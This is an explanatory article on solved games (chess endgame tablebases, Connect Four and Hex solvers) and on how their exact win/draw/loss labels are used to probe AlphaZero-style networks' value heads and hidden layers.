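# Chess endgame tablebases and solved small games as exact value labels for probing game-playing networks

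## What is a solved game, and what is a value probe?

A game is solved when someone has worked out its result under perfect play, in which neither side ever makes a move that worsens its own result. Tic-tac-toe, for example, is a draw. Chess as a whole remains unsolved, but computers have solved every chess ending with seven or fewer pieces, including the kings. They have also solved Connect Four and small boards of Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Every position in these solutions has a correct answer, which is a win, a draw or a loss.

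Neural networks that play these games also give each position a number estimating how the game will end, which researchers can check against the correct answer. A network turns its input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called hidden activations. A value probe is a small classifier, trained separately from the network, that predicts the correct answer from a layer's activations. If it succeeds on positions it wasn't trained on, that layer contains information about the result in an easily readable form.

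### The exact value of a position

The definition applies to games with two players who take turns, where one side's gain is the other's loss, nothing is hidden or left to chance, and every game ends after finitely many moves. A position here includes everything the rules depend on: the pieces, the side to move and, in chess, matters such as how often the position has already occurred. The exact value $V^*(s)$ of a position $s$ is its result under perfect play, scored for the side to move: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Takizawa (2026), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, states the usual recursion. If the game is over at $s$, the rules give the value. Otherwise

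$$V^*(s) = \max_{m} \; -V^*(s \cdot m)$$

where $m$ runs over the legal moves and $s \cdot m$ is the position after the move. The minus sign is there because the turn passes to the opponent, whose win is the mover's loss.

Take a game with six positions, A to F. White moves at A and can go to B or C. Black moves at B and can go to D or E; at C Black has only one move, to F. The game ends at D, E and F, where White would have been next to move. The calculation starts at the end and works back:

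| Position | Side to move | Calculation | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | White | game over, White has won | +1 |
| E | White | game over, White has lost | −1 |
| F | White | game over, draw | 0 |
| B | Black | larger of −(+1) and −(−1) | +1 |
| C | Black | −(0) | 0 |
| A | White | larger of −(+1) and −(0) | 0 |

So A is a draw, and White holds it by moving to C. Moving to B is strictly a mistake, meaning a move that worsens the exact value, because Black can reply with E and win. It could still be a decent gamble. If one careless player played both sides and moved from B to D nine times in ten, White would average +0.8 from B. That average is B's own-play value for that player, and it doesn't affect B's exact value.

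A move that mates at once has the same exact value as one that wins in sixty more moves, because the value does not measure speed. The scoring rule also matters. Takizawa points out that Othello scored by win, draw and loss is formally a different game from Othello scored by disc margin, and the best moves may differ between them.

### Ultra-weak, weak and strong solutions

Some solutions of a game don't give a value for every position. In *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, Allis (1994) set out three levels of solution that researchers still use.

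An ultra-weak solution gives only the value of the starting position. The standard example is Hex, where draws are impossible and an extra stone never hurts its owner. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy to win, which is a contradiction. The first player must therefore have a winning strategy on a board of any size, but the argument doesn't show which moves to play.

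A weak solution adds a strategy for each player that secures at least the starting position's value against any replies. Allis requires that the strategy run on "reasonable resources", meaning something like a state-of-the-art computer and several minutes per move. Without that condition, chess would already count as solved, because a search of the entire game tree would in principle find the right moves. A strong solution provides such a strategy from every legal position, and therefore each position's exact value.

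Weak and strong solutions differ greatly in practice. A program with a weak solution of tic-tac-toe only has to guarantee a draw, so it may pass up a win when its opponent blunders. Its proof can also skip whole regions of the game. In the six-position game, a search that examines E before D can stop after E, because E already gives Black the best possible result and D cannot affect the value of A. If D began a long continuation instead of ending the game, no position in that continuation would get a value.

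Weak solutions take less computation because of this skipping. To prove what one player can guarantee, a solver needs to examine only one good move at each of that player's turns, but every reply at the opponent's. In an idealised tree with $b$ moves at each position and a depth of $d$ moves, a weak solution with perfect move ordering therefore needs on the order of $b^{d/2}$ positions, compared with $b^d$ for the full tree. With ten moves per position and games twenty moves long, that is about $10^{10}$ positions instead of $10^{20}$.

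Testing a network requires values for all sorts of positions, including those from its own games, where both sides make mistakes. A weak solution may not provide values for these positions. Takizawa's 2026 paper proposes an intermediate level, semi-strong solving, which gives exact values for every position that can arise while at least one player always plays a designated perfect move. For Connect Four, this requires 9,074 times fewer positions than the full set reachable under the rules. But it may well leave out positions that arise after both players make mistakes, which a network test also needs to label.

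The alternative to a complete table is a solver, a program that computes the exact value of a position on request. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023), which establishes that standard Othello is a draw, uses both. Its accompanying program looks up results in a table while more than 36 squares are empty, then passes the position to Edax, an Othello program that calculates the rest of the game exactly. A solver can substitute for a strong solution only if it is fast. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2021) used 160,000 positions for each continuous label. A solver that took ten minutes per position would need about three years on one machine to label that many.

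### An AlphaZero-style network

Most of the networks that researchers have compared with exact values follow the design of AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a single network with two outputs,

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

where $s$ is the position, $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights, $\mathbf{p}$ gives a probability for each move, and $v$ is an estimate of the result on the scale from −1 to +1.

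Both outputs come from the same shared layers. In the chess network that McGrath and colleagues studied, the input is 119 grids of 8 by 8 numbers, which record where each kind of piece stands now and stood over the previous seven turns, plus details such as castling rights. The input passes through twenty shared layers, each of which produces 16,384 activations. From the second layer on, each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output, so information can pass through many layers with little change. After the last shared layer, the network splits into a value head, which computes $v$, and a policy head, which computes $\mathbf{p}$ over an encoding with room for 4,672 moves.

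AlphaZero chooses its moves with a tree search, which examines possible continuations one at a time, rather than just playing the move its policy head rates most probable. Each pass starts at the current position and follows moves that combine a high policy probability, a high average value so far and few previous visits, until it reaches a position new to the search. The network evaluates that position, and the search uses the result to update the averages along the path. In a match, the program then plays the move with the most visits. The search averages over the positions below a move, whereas the recursion for the exact value $V^*$ takes a maximum at every step. Even a long search therefore computes something different from $V^*$ unless its visits settle on the best moves.

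Training uses self-play. The weights start out random, the program plays both sides using the search, and each finished game scores −1, 0 or +1 under the rules. Training adjusts the weights to bring $v$ closer to these results, which are not the results of perfect play, and $\mathbf{p}$ closer to the search's distribution of visits. For chess, Silver and colleagues generated 44 million games this way. They gave the program the rules but no human games and no endgame tablebase, the database of exact values that conventional chess programs use when few pieces remain. The same training method works for different games, but the trained weights do not transfer. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, so a study of Hex or Connect Four starts with a network trained on that game.

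### A linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe in work on image recognition, and compared it to a thermometer: it takes a reading at some point in the network and leaves the network as it was. For exact values the procedure goes as follows. A researcher collects positions and looks up the label of each one, win, draw or loss for the side to move. The researcher runs every position through the finished network, whose weights stay frozen, and records the activations $h$ at one layer. The probe is the function

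$$\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

which forms three weighted sums of the activations, one per label, and converts them into three probabilities. Fitting the probe means choosing the weights $W$ and $b$ that give the correct labels the highest probability over a set of training positions. This problem has no false optima in which the fitting could get stuck, so the outcome does not depend on a lucky start. The researcher then repeats the whole exercise at other layers.

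A probe's score counts only on held-out positions, which were not used to fit it. A probe on one of AlphaZero's chess layers has 49,155 adjustable numbers, three for each activation plus three more. With 100,000 training positions, that is about two positions per number, so the probe can score well on its training set by fitting chance patterns in the sample. To guard against this, McGrath and colleagues removed duplicate positions, added a penalty that pushes most of the probe's weights towards zero, tuned the penalty on one set of 30,000 positions and reported accuracy on another.

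A position determines its exact value, so the network's input already contains all the information needed to find that value, and no later layer can add any. But the information may be in a form that is hard to use. Alain and Bengio give the example of a photograph of a lion printed as raw computer code, in which nobody could spot the lion. Layers can rearrange the information until a weighted sum is enough to read off the value, and a linear probe measures how well that works at a given layer. The probe has to be simple, because a powerful enough classifier could in principle work out the exact value from the bare board with no help from the network.

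The label matters as much as the probe. In *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025), probes on a language model trained on Othello moves predict whether each square is empty, holds one's own disc or holds the opponent's. Those labels describe the current board. An exact value summarizes every continuation from that board, so a probe that reads it accurately may be evidence that the network has computed something about the future of the game. But Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe can find information the network never uses, and Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that a raw score has no fixed meaning by itself.

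### Three comparisons with the exact value

An exact value can serve as the yardstick for three different things, and results for one do not carry over to the others.

The most direct test is to compare the value head's output $v$ with the exact value $V^*$ and check, for instance, whether drawn positions receive values near zero.

To check the chosen move, the researcher looks up the exact value before and after it and counts a mistake if the value got worse for the player who moved. Haque, Wei and Müller (2021) did this in *On the Road to Perfection?* for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of the AlphaZero type, in endings with three and four pieces. They measured errors separately for the policy head alone and for the full program with its tree search.

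To study the hidden activations, the researcher needs a probe. The probe shows what information someone could read from a layer, but not whether or how the network uses it.

All three can disagree on a single position. Suppose the position is a draw and the value head outputs +0.6. The estimate is too optimistic, but the network may still choose a correct move, because in many drawn positions most moves keep the draw. Where there is only one legal move, as at C in the small game above, the network can't choose a wrong one, however poor its evaluation. A probe halfway up the network might correctly classify the drawn position, in which case the later layers have lost or overridden information that was readable earlier.

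Exact labels are useful in all three comparisons because they contain no human or engine judgement. Many of the labels in McGrath and colleagues' study came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose evaluation is a weighted sum of features that people designed and tuned. Those labels suited a study of whether human chess concepts appear inside AlphaZero, but they would not suit a test of whether AlphaZero evaluates a position correctly. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against that same version of Stockfish, so where the two evaluations differ, the label may well be wrong. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) makes the same distinction between engines, which find strong moves but usually guarantee nothing, and tablebases, which play perfectly by lookup. If a network or probe disagrees with a tablebase, the network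 or probe is wrong, given the tablebase's own rules for what counts as a win. However, exact labels exist only for solved positions, which in chess means those with at most seven pieces on the board.

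## How are exact values computed for chess endgames, Connect Four and Hex?

Exact values come from either a complete table or a solver. Tables suit chess endgames, solvers suit Hex, and Connect Four has good versions of both. The method determines what each label contains and how many labels are practical to obtain for comparison with a network.

### Chess: working backwards from checkmate

The recursion for $V^*$ assumes that every game ends. Chess guarantees this only by counting repeated positions and moves without a capture or pawn move, and a table with a separate entry for every possible history would be impossibly large. Tablebases therefore leave out the history, which means play can repeat forever. Suppose White's only move in position P leads to Q, and Black's only move in Q leads back to P. The recursion requires $V^*(P) = -V^*(Q)$, which holds if both positions are draws but also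 if White wins both. The correct value is a draw because nobody ever gives mate, but the recursion alone does not determine this.

Retrograde analysis avoids the problem by starting from the checkmates and working backwards. A position counts as won only if the winner can force mate from it. Richard Bellman proposed the method for chess and checkers in 1965, and Thomas Ströhlein's 1970 thesis applied it to six small endings. One of them, king and rook against king, is small enough to follow from start to finish. White has the rook here. Squares are named by column (a to h from White's left) and then row (1 to 8 from White's side).

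1. The program lists the legal positions. There are 249,984 ways to put three pieces on different squares. The kings may not stand next to each other, and rotations and mirror images share a value, which leaves 28,056 positions with Black to move. A similar list covers White to move.
2. It marks the checkmates. There are 27 of them, including the one with Black's king on b8, White's king on b6 and the rook on h8.
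3. It steps back to White's turn. If White has at least one move into a marked position, White wins. With the rook on h1 instead of h8, for example, White mates by moving it to h8.
4. It steps back to Black's turn. Black is lost if every legal move leads to a position that the program has already marked as a win for White. With Black's king on a8, White's on b6 and the rook on h1, Black can only go to b8 and be mated. This pass finds 78 positions that are lost in one move.
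5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until a pass finds nothing new. The last pass to find anything adds 390 positions in which Black survives for 16 moves.
6. It calls the remaining positions draws. With Black to move there are 2,796, about a tenth of the total. In many of them Black can simply take an undefended rook.

Step 4 takes more work than step 3 because White needs only one winning move, while Black is lost only if every move loses. Ronald de Man, who created the widely used Syzygy tablebases, explained how his program handles this in replies to Koistinen (2026), in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, and to others on the chess programming forum TalkChess. After each batch of new wins, the program collects the positions from which the opponent could have moved into one of them. It then checks every other move from each of these candidates, including captures, and keeps only the positions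 where every move loses.

A capture leads to an ending with fewer pieces, so the table for that ending must be finished first. In king and rook against king, for example, if Black takes the rook, only the two kings remain, and the program must already have that ending stored as a draw. A table for eight pieces therefore depends on tables for seven. It also depends on other eight-piece tables if there are pawns, because promotion changes the material without changing the number of pieces. Lichess' *Op1*, an article about the site's newest tables, gives the example of king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn. To label that ending correctly, a program must first generate 175 other eight-piece endings. If it considered only promotions to a queen, 8 would be enough, but some labels would be wrong because the only good move is occasionally to promote to a lesser piece.

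Calling these labels exact assumes that the programs have no bugs. A verification program can check that every entry agrees with the entries one move later, or two people can generate the same table independently and compare the results. In 2026, de Man independently generated the table for four knights against two rooks, an ending with more than 500 billion positions, and got statistics identical to those of Marc Bourzutschky, who has worked on large tablebases for over twenty years.

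### Distance and the fifty-move rule

Retrograde analysis gives a distance for free, because the pass in which a position receives its mark shows how far it is from mate. Programmers usually count in plies, where one ply is a move by one player. If the winner plays for the fastest mate and the loser for the slowest, the distance $d$ in plies is

$$d(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is checkmate} \\ 1 + \min_{m:\,V^*(s \cdot m) = -1} d(s \cdot m) & \text{if } V^*(s) = +1 \\ 1 + \max_{m} d(s \cdot m) & \text{if } V^*(s) = -1 \end{cases}$$

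Drawn positions have no distance to mate. In the rook ending with Black's king on a8, White's king on c5, White's rook on h1 and White to move, the distance is three plies, which chess players call mate in two. White's king moves to b6, Black's king has to move to b8, and the rook mates on h8.

Mate is not the only event that a table can count towards. Lichess describes three measures in common use:

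- Distance to mate is the number of moves to checkmate.
- Distance to conversion is the number of moves to checkmate, or to a capture or promotion that keeps the win.
- Distance to zeroing is the number of moves to checkmate, or to a capture or any pawn move that keeps the win.

For the same won position, the distance to zeroing is never larger than the distance to conversion, which is never larger than the distance to mate. Minimising different distances can lead to different moves. Suppose White's queen can take a rook immediately and mate on the third move, or leave the rook alone and mate on the second. Minimising the distance to mate means leaving the rook, while minimising the distance to conversion means taking it, because the capture achieves conversion in one move. Probes trained on different distances therefore learn different targets, even on the same positions.

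The name "zeroing" comes from the fifty-move rule. Either player may claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, and a capture or pawn move resets the count to zero. Some forced wins are too slow for this rule. With two bishops against a knight, the stronger side can need as many as 66 moves to force the first capture or mate, so a competent defender will claim the draw first. Chess programmers call such a position a cursed win for the stronger side and a blessed loss for the weaker one. The rule never affects endings with fewer than five pieces, but the longest distance to zeroing exceeds 80 moves with up to five pieces, 240 with up to six and 510 with up to seven.

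Whether a win stands under the fifty-move rule also depends on what comes after the next capture. A player could reach a capture well within fifty moves but enter an ending that is a cursed win, which the rule turns into a draw. The Syzygy tables account for this by giving five results: win, cursed win, draw, blessed loss and loss. To get a win/draw/loss label, a researcher has to decide how to count cursed wins and blessed losses. If the network learned from games played under the fifty-move rule, both should count as draws, since that is how those games end under perfect play.

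Even then, the label assumes that the count of plies since the last capture or pawn move is zero. If the count is already 80 and the table gives 30 plies to the next capture or pawn move, the total of 110 exceeds the limit of 100. The defender can then claim a draw in the actual game, although the table lists the position as a win.

### What tablebases leave out

Besides the count of moves, a table also omits which positions have already occurred. It has the same entry for a position on its first appearance and on its third, when a player could claim a draw by repetition. This rarely matters for the theoretical result, because a winner who reduces the distance with each move never repeats a position. It does matter when judging play by the win/draw/loss label alone. A player can shuffle a rook back and forth in a won position, keeping the label at "win" with every move, and never win the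 game. None of these moves counts as a mistake if a mistake is defined as a move that worsens the exact value.

Some networks also take earlier positions as input. The AlphaZero chess network that McGrath and colleagues studied receives the board from the previous seven turns, but a position taken from a table comes without a history. The researcher has to invent one or leave that part of the input blank, and either choice might change the output.

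Tablebases also leave out castling, the joint move of king and rook that a player may make only if neither has moved. Positions where castling is still possible are rare with so few pieces, making up under 0.2% of the eight-piece total according to Lichess. But Erik Pogosyants composed a chess problem whose intended solution ends with mate by castling, so tablebases don't contain that solution. Tablebases do include the other history-dependent move, the *en passant* capture of a pawn that has just advanced two squares, because it is common enough in pawn endings.

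Tables also contain positions that no real game could produce. In *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, de Man, writing as syzygy, gave the longest win for the side with four knights against two rooks. Another forum member pointed out that two of the knights were giving check at once, which no single move can bring about. De Man had noticed this but kept such positions, partly so that his counts would match other people's and partly because it is hard to decide which positions to remove once one starts. Their values are correct in that perfect play from them has a definite result. But self-play never produces anything like them, so a network's errors on them may be poor evidence of how it evaluates ordinary endings.

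Researchers also need to read the Syzygy files with the proper software, because decoding the raw entries directly would give some wrong labels. To save space, the compression program may store a draw as a loss if the player to move can reach the draw by an immediate capture. The reading software checks captures anyway, so it still returns the correct value.

### Seven pieces, and some of eight

Bojun Guo and de Man completed the first free set of seven-piece tables in 2018, as revoof announced on Lichess in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. These tables cover 423,836,835,667,331 positions and take up 18.4 terabytes. By comparison, results and zeroing distances take up less than a gigabyte for positions with up to five pieces and about 150 gigabytes for positions with up to six.

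Mate distances are harder to get. A Moscow State University team computed them for seven-piece endgames in 2012 on the Lomonosov supercomputer and found a position where White needs 549 moves to mate. The tables took up 140 terabytes and have been offline since a ransomware attack in 2021. In practice, a study that needs distance to mate rather than distance to zeroing is limited to six pieces.

Eight pieces allow about $3.8 \times 10^{16}$ legal positions, almost a hundred times as many as seven. Kirill Kryukov, replying to syzygy (2026) in *Tablebase suggestion*, counted 87,076,702,767,652 positions in the largest single eight-piece ending, about a fifth of the seven-piece total. Nobody has generated the full eight-piece set, but Bourzutschky computed a partial one, which Lichess announced in February 2026.

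The partial set covers positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same column, so that neither can promote unless something is captured. This restriction removes most of the work, since only 120 of the 2,256 ways to place two pawns are opposing pairs. More importantly, any move that isn't a capture leaves the two pawns facing each other. Every move therefore leads either to another position in the set or to a seven-piece position that already has a value, and the program never needs the tables for eight-piece positions without pawns.

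The set has about $5.0 \times 10^{14}$ positions, fills 63 tebibytes and gives distances to conversion. It leaves out endings in which one side has only a king and a pawn. It contains only 1.3% of all eight-piece positions but can label about half of the eight-piece endings in practical games, because a game starts with eight opposing pairs of pawns and one of them often survives. The conversion distance doesn't account for the fifty-move rule, so some of the wins may be cursed.

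De Man's new generator can in principle produce any eight-piece table with no pawns or one pawn on an ordinary computer with enough memory and disk space. By early June 2026 it had produced three of the 2,520 tables needed. All three cover unusual endings with four or more knights, whose tables are comparatively small because swapping identical pieces doesn't create a new position. De Man estimated that the complete set would occupy 1.5 to 2 petabytes, and told Koistinen and others that one machine would need "many decades" to generate it. At about a month each, the 792 tables with exactly one pawn would alone take one machine 66 years. Many machines could share the work, and Koistinen said that hosting two to three petabytes was affordable, but de Man does not expect a full set before the end of 2030.

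The sizes of the new files also give a rough idea of how predictable the labels are. For six knights against a bare king, the distances take up 1.64 gigabytes and the results only 46 megabytes. According to De Man, this is because the material is so unequal that the result is nearly always the same. A classifier could therefore guess these results from very little information. For four knights against two rooks, where the result is often in doubt, the results take up 19 gigabytes and the distances under 5 gigabytes.

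### Connect Four: a solver and a table

In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping discs into an upright grid of seven columns and six rows. A disc falls to the lowest free cell in its column. The first player to line up four discs horizontally, vertically or diagonally wins, and a full board with no such line is a draw.

James Allen solved Connect Four in 1988, and Victor Allis solved it independently 15 days later. The first player wins by starting in the centre. Allis relied more on rules about the end of the game than on brute force, and such rules let a program settle many positions without playing them out. One of them, claimeven, has the second player always reply in the column the opponent has just used. Every column has six cells, so the second player gets every cell in the even-numbered rows. The first player therefore wants a threat, meaning an empty cell that would complete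 a line of four, in an odd-numbered row. Once six columns are full, 36 discs have been played and the first player moves next, so the first player gets the odd cells of the last column. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Connect Four / Intro to A.I. and Board Representation*, the first player wins if they have an odd threat and the second player has only an even one.

Testing a network also requires values for other positions, which John Tromp made available in the 1990s. His applet in *John's Connect Four Playground* plays perfectly using a 12-kilobyte file of results for positions after eight plies. Beyond eight plies, searching to the end of the game takes only seconds.

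Most recent studies could use an existing solver by Pascal Pons. As Pons explains in *Rules of the Game*, it uses alpha-beta search, which works forward from the position in question and keeps two bounds. Alpha is the score that the player to move can already secure, and beta is the most that the opponent will have to concede. Once the search finds a move that scores at least beta, it can skip the alternatives, because the opponent already has a better option earlier in the line and will avoid the position. The results remain exact because the skipped moves cannot affect the answer.

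Pons's solver gives a score instead of a bare result. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, used it to judge a network's moves and set out the formula. If $n$ discs are on the board, a move $m$ in position $s$ scores

$$\sigma(s, m) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{7 \times 6 + 1 - n}{2} & \text{if } m \text{ wins at once} \\[2mm] -v(s \cdot m) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

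where $v$, the score of a position, is the highest score among its moves. The score is 0 for a draw. Suppose 35 discs are down and the player to move can complete a line. The score is $(43 - 35)/2 = 4$. With an even number of discs, the division leaves a half, which the solver's code rounds down.

Each player has 21 discs, and a player who wins with disc number $k$ scores $22 - k$. In the example, the second player has used 17 discs and wins with the eighteenth, so the score is 4. A win with the last disc scores 1. The sign of the score is the exact value $V^*$, and a larger positive score means a faster win. The score is not the number of moves left, although Pons's introductory page describes it that way. In the example, the score is 4 but the game ends on the next move. Anyone who wants a distance label has to calculate it from the score and the number of discs on the board.

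The solver is fast enough to label large samples. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026) evaluated networks against an alpha-beta solver of this kind in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*. It solved every position in less than a second and most in less than a tenth of a second. At a tenth of a second each, labelling 100,000 positions would take under three hours on one machine.

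A complete table of Connect Four positions is now available for still larger samples. Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*, computed the result of all 4,531,985,219,092 positions in 47 hours, using one processor core and 128 gigabytes of memory. The files take up 89.6 gigabytes, or about 0.16 bits per position. Earlier researchers had considered such a table infeasible, and one group had estimated that its method would need 93 days on a machine with 192 gigabytes.

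The file is this small because the table stores sets of positions as binary decision diagrams instead of listing positions one by one. A binary decision diagram is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the board, and following the answers for a given position leads to "in the set" or "not in the set". The diagram merges branches that would continue identically, so a modest chart can describe billions of positions. Its size depends heavily on the choice of questions. The standard encoding has 85: two per cell, to record whether it is empty or whose disc is there, and one for the side to move. The program ran out of memory with this encoding. Böck needed only 50 questions, using an encoding that adds an extra row on top of the board and has one question per cell instead of two. In each column, the highest "yes" marks the lowest free cell, and below it "yes" means a disc of the first player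 and "no" a disc of the second.

The calculation first goes forward from the empty board and finds the set of positions that can arise after each ply, up to the full board at 42. Then it works backwards, one ply at a time. A finished game with a line of four is a loss for the player whose turn it would be, and a full board without one is a draw. For the other positions, the program applies these rules in order:

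- A position is won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
- Otherwise it is drawn if some move leads to a drawn position.
- Otherwise it is lost.

The Connect Four computation is also retrograde analysis, but it is simpler than in chess. Every move adds a disc, so positions can't repeat and one pass over each ply is enough. Positions still without a value at the end are losses, because no move from them reaches anything better, whereas in chess they are draws because the players can go on forever.

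The table gives only the result, so Böck added an alpha-beta search that consults it to find the fastest win. The search took 9.2 seconds to confirm that the first player wins from the empty board on the 41st ply, compared with 128 seconds without the table. The 41st ply is the first player's 21st and last disc, so Pons's score for the empty board is 1. All the files are public, and Takizawa's code for the semi-strong solution of Connect Four uses them.

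Böck also lists how many positions are won, drawn and lost after each ply. Of the seven possible first moves, one wins, two draw and four lose. Draws make up 8% of positions after eight plies and less than 2% after twenty, but nearly half of all full boards. The counts include finished games. After 27 plies, 35% of positions already contain a line of four, which shows who won. A researcher who sampled positions from the table at random would therefore be testing a network partly on finished games.

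### Hex: proving a win without playing it out

A Hex board is a diamond of hexagonal cells. Each player owns two opposite sides, and they take turns placing a stone on any empty cell. The first to join their two sides with an unbroken chain of their stones wins. Stones are never moved or captured.

In Hex, the first player can force a win from an empty board of any size, by John Nash's strategy-stealing argument. Draws are impossible because the only way to stop a player from connecting their two sides is to build a chain across their path, and that chain connects the other two sides. One player must therefore have a winning strategy. If the second player had one, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy to win instead. If the strategy ever called for the cell that already held the extra stone, the first player could place another stone anywhere and carry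 on.

The strategy-stealing argument gives only one label for each Hex board size, because it relies on the empty board being the same for both players, and that stops being true once there is a stone on it. A solver has to find the values of all other positions, and there are too many to list. Boige and colleagues estimate that a 7×7 board has about $10^{22}$ positions, two billion times as many as Connect Four, and consider this too many for a general search program. Hex solvers succeed because they can often prove who will win long before either player has connected their two sides.

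Hex solvers use virtual connections. The simplest is the bridge, in which two stones of one colour are not touching but share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent takes one of these cells, the owner takes the other and joins the stones. The owner can therefore guarantee the connection even if the opponent moves first, and needs only those two cells to do so.

A solver builds longer connections out of short ones. If one stone is virtually connected to a second, and the second to a third, then the first is also virtually connected to the third, provided the two links don't need any of the same empty cells. If they shared a cell, the opponent could play there and break one link while the owner repaired the other.

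Another rule combines threats. Suppose White has two ways to complete a connection with one more move. One needs cells *a*, *b* and *c*, and the other needs *c* and *d*. Black has to play at *c*, because a stone anywhere else leaves one of the threats intact. The solver can therefore ignore all of Black's other moves, which on a 7×7 board might be thirty or more. If the two threats had no cell in common, Black couldn't stop both and White would already be connected. When a virtual connection joins a player's two sides, the game is decided, even if half the board is still empty.

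Solvers save further work by eliminating inferior cells. A cell is dead if its colour can't affect the winner, however the players fill the rest of the board, so the solver can put a stone of either colour there. A group of cells is captured if one player can answer any intrusion in a way that makes the intruding stone dead, so the solver can fill the group with that player's stones. A cell is dominated if another move is at least as good, and the solver can then skip it.

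What remains still needs a search, and solvers usually choose proof-number search, which Allis developed with two colleagues after the work on Connect Four. The aim is to prove that a particular player wins by examining as few positions as possible. Each position $s$ gets a proof number $\mathrm{pn}$, the smallest number of unsettled positions that would have to turn out well to prove the win, and a disproof number $\mathrm{dn}$, the smallest number that would have to turn out badly to refute it. A new, unsettled position starts with 1 for both. When it is that player's turn,

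$$\mathrm{pn}(s) = \min_m \mathrm{pn}(s \cdot m), \qquad \mathrm{dn}(s) = \sum_m \mathrm{dn}(s \cdot m)$$

because one winning move is enough, but a refutation has to deal with all of them. On the opponent's turn, the minimum and the sum change places. If the player has three moves with proof numbers 4, 2 and 7, the position's own proof number is 2. If the opponent had those three moves, it would be 13. The search always goes next to a position that would help settle the question most cheaply, so it favours lines in which the opponent has few replies. Those are exactly the lines that virtual connections produce. The method also suits Hex because there are no draws. Refuting a win proves a loss, whereas in chess or Connect Four it would take a second search to tell a loss from a draw.

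A group at the University of Alberta led by Ryan Hayward combined these techniques in a series of solvers. One solver shares its open-source code with MoHex, the group's Hex-playing program, which uses Monte Carlo tree search. In 2009 the group finished solving every first move on the 8×8 board. In 2013 Jakub Pawlewicz and Hayward did the same for 9×9 and also solved one first move on 10×10, near the centre. Others may have gone further since. The hardest 9×9 openings took months of computing, so researchers may not be able to label thousands of positions on that board, even though its openings are solved. Labelling that many is practical on 7×7, where Boige and colleagues used a solver based on virtual connections to test their networks.

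The Hex solver determines which side wins but not how many moves the win takes, because of the shortcuts it uses. A search that stops at a virtual connection has proved that one side will win without playing out the remaining moves. Filling in dead and captured cells doesn't change the winner, but it adds stones that neither player placed, which makes any count of moves wrong. Finding the shortest win would require searching without these shortcuts, and the 7×7 board is too large for that.

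The Hex solver can't distinguish a quick win from a slow one, which limits what a Hex study can measure. When every move loses, it also can't identify the move that delays the loss longest, so Boige and colleagues have it play arbitrarily. This makes it a weaker opponent for a network than the Connect Four solver, even though its value for each position is just as exact.

### The labels compared

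| Game | Positions | What the label contains | Cost of one label | Caveats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, up to 7 pieces | 4.3 × 10¹⁴ | Result, with cursed wins separate, and distance to zeroing; distance to mate up to 6 pieces | A lookup; 18.4 TB for seven pieces, under 1 GB for up to five | No castling or repetition; assumes the fifty-move count is at zero |
| Chess, 8 pieces with opposing pawns | 5.0 × 10¹⁴ | Result and distance to conversion | One or two lookups; 63 TiB | 1.3% of eight-piece positions; some wins may be cursed |
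| Connect Four | 4.5 × 10¹² | Result from Böck's table; result and speed from Pons's solver | A lookup in 89.6 GB, or under a second with a solver | Many entries are finished games; the solver's score is not a distance |
| Hex, 7×7 | About 10²² | Win or loss | A search whose length depends on the position | No distance, so moves with the same result are not ranked |

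## Does a self-play network predict perfect play or its own play?

The value head of an AlphaZero-style network learns to predict how the program's own games end, including the effects of its mistakes. If the program often fails to win a theoretically won position, the value head is trained to output less than 1 there. Comparing its outputs with exact values therefore measures both how well the program plays and how well it evaluates positions. Some training schemes bring the value head closer to the exact value $V^*$, either by changing its target or by correcting the training games with tablebases.

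### What the AlphaZero loss rewards

Training reduces a loss that compares both of the network's outputs with the records of self-play. For each recorded position $s_i$, let $\boldsymbol{\pi}_i$ be the search's distribution of visits and $z_i$ the game's result for the side to move. Boige and colleagues write the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_i \big(v_\theta(s_i) - z_i\big)^2 - \sum_i \boldsymbol{\pi}_i^{\top} \log \mathbf{p}_\theta(s_i)$$

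The first sum trains the value head to predict $z_i$, which depends on every move both sides played afterward. The second trains the policy head. The exact value doesn't appear in either sum.

Suppose the same position comes up 1,000 times in training, and the side to move wins 512 of the games and draws the other 488. If the value head outputs $v$, its average squared error is $0.512(1-v)^2 + 0.488v^2$. This is lowest at $v = 0.512$, where it is about 0.25. An output of 1 gives 0.488, nearly twice as much, even if the position really is a win. More generally,

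$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v - z)^2\big] = \big(v - V^{\pi}(s)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(z)$$

where $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the own-play value, the average result when the program plays on from $s$ with its own policy $\pi$. The variance of the results doesn't depend on $v$, so the best possible output is $V^{\pi}(s)$.

These numbers arise, for example, when White has a won position but must find three exact moves to win, and any other move at those points leads to a draw. White finds each of the three with probability 0.8.

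| Exact moves still needed | Exact value for White | Own-play value for White |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.8³ = 0.512 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8² = 0.64 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

The exact value stays at 1 throughout, while the own-play value rises with each correct move.

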